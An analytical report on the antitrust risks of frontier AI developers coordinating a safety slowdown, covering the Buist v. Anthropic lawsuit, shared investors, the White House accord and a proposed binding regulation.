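The case also suggests that joint safety standards carry legal risk. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former senior official in the antitrust division, said that developers could face a similar charge if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. A common standard is therefore less risky when it sets a minimum and leaves each developer free to do more. An agreement to limit speed cannot be designed this way, because it has to set a maximum to work.

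### Exemption, guidance or neither

Antitrust officials have mostly been sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use both to keep newcomers out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for work on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, wrote that there was no AI exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it.

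The officials are persuasive about research and warnings, but none of them approves a joint limit on speed in the statements quoted in Mondaq. Kanter also said AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. When officials call existing law sufficient, they may therefore mean that it allows useful cooperation and rightly forbids a collective slowdown. Developers that want one would still need an exemption.

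Others think uncertainty is already discouraging lawful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside frontier developers that working with competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny, and cites Anthropic's request for guidance on what regulators would allow. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to address this fear. Holland & Knight sees a possible role for a safe harbour, a law that lists protected forms of conduct. Some AI companies have gone further and approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

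The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, in which it tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. It was also considering new guidance in September, but appears to have issued none on AI safety by mid-November. That month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a group of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Their most common view was that developers needed no antitrust exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

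Even if the agencies issue guidance, a customer who believes that developers have formed a cartel can still bring a private lawsuit. The guidance describes what the agencies intend to do. Judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed Buist v. Anthropic in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business that makes Grok) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and ask for an injunction and triple damages.

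Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the case rests on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for an exemption shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that proceeding without one shows intent.

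According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but they object to competitors deciding this among themselves.

The public statements prove that the companies discussed slowing down, but they are weaker evidence that the companies agreed to do it. None of the replies named a limit on compute or a release date. Altman's remark about not waiting referred to the work of giving people confidence in AI safety, which could mean tests and evaluators. Lehane's remark could be more damaging, depending on what the companies had been working on. Safety research could be lawful, but the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the companies had compared training schedules.

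The plaintiffs also have to show that customers lost something. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 four days after they sued, and by late November OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. These launches make a general slowdown hard to see, although the plaintiffs could argue that better models would otherwise have come sooner. OpenAI did shelve one model in September, but reportedly because of its own test results.

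If a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million people, they would lose $120 million in a year, and triple damages would be $360 million. The case appears to have produced no ruling by early December 2026, so it has not yet clarified the law.

### What shared investors add

Amazon and Microsoft have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and supply both with compute. They may therefore know when each developer expects new capacity, which is a clue to when it could train its next model. If Amazon passed this information between the developers, they could coordinate without meeting.

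American courts call such an arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. A supplier or distributor acts as the hub and carries assurances between competitors, who are the spokes. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a conspiracy of this kind among book publishers to raise e-book prices. A hub-and-spoke conspiracy still requires an agreement among the competitors, even if only a tacit one. An investor that holds shares in two developers and keeps their secrets separate has not taken part in a conspiracy.

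There is no public evidence that an investor has carried such messages between OpenAI and Anthropic. Keeping separate teams for each developer would reduce the risk, but outsiders cannot easily check how well this works. FTC staff found signs that several companies did not keep even their investments and cloud sales separate.

Google is in a different position because it develops its own frontier models. It is a defendant in Buist v. Anthropic, and it also supplies Anthropic and owns part of it. If the two companies agreed to limit training, Google could check Anthropic's orders to see whether it was keeping its promise. Verification would make the limit more effective as a safety measure, but it would also make a cartel more stable, since companies are less likely to cheat when their rivals can see them. Reporting compute use to a government agency or an independent auditor would allow the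 same check without giving the information to a competitor.

An investor could also profit from a slower race. The theory of common ownership predicts that a shareholder in two rivals gains when they compete less hard. The investor's cloud business would normally lose sales if developers trained less, but compute commitments protect it for some years. Anthropic, for example, owes Amazon minimum payments even if it trains fewer models.

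The developers might profit too. About two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending goes to training, research and internal use. A joint limit that cut that part by a quarter would free about a sixth of its compute to serve customers, who have wanted more than it could supply. Anthropic could then earn more from its existing models without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

That possible profit gives a court a reason to doubt companies that say they are sacrificing revenue for safety, though it does not make a slowdown illegal or show that the safety concerns are insincere. The doubt would be smaller if the developers spent the freed compute on safety research and let an outsider confirm it.

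### Joint limits, the White House accord and a binding rule

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Of the four platform companies that have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, Google and Nvidia signed but Amazon and Microsoft did not.

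| | Joint limits among developers | White House accord | Binding common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that agree | Six companies | Every developer the law reaches |
| Limit on speed | Yes | No | Possible |
| If a company breaks it | Rivals may stop complying | Criticism | Legal penalties |
| Antitrust risk | High without an exemption | Low | Low |

The accord carries little antitrust risk because each company can follow it and still decide when to train and release its models. For the same reason, it does little to end a race. Gan's model even predicts that audits without a speed limit would lead developers to speed up. The accord's value also depends on what the auditors can see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual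 property.

Joint limits could slow the race directly, but they would be legally risky and fragile. Courts will not enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law, so a developer could leave whenever it saw an advantage. Any developer that refused to join could continue at full speed.

A binding rule would avoid both problems within the country that adopted it, because each developer would be obeying the law instead of keeping a promise to its rivals. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to control the pace, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

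*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, outlines such a law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. The law would also require embedded evaluators, limit the pace of development and prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and he opposes letting compliance protect developers from lawsuits.

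Critics think such a law would protect Anthropic from competition. Il Foglio calls this raising rivals' costs, where a company accepts a burden and then asks the government to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That $200 million a year is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would be twice the annual revenue of a startup earning $100 million. Applying the strictest duties only to developers of the most capable models would spare most small companies, though it would not help a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

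Lawmakers would also need a way to measure the speed of development. In November, OpenAI published figures on how much the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining and proposed using this improvement as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It would give regulators a common metric, but it wouldn't measure the abilities a model gains in later training, which are a large part of the total. A limit on compute would be easier to check, but developers could get around it by finding more efficient methods.

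Measurement is even harder across borders. The New Indian Express notes that satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls on chips and seek an agreement with China, which means asking China to cooperate while trying to hold back its AI industry.
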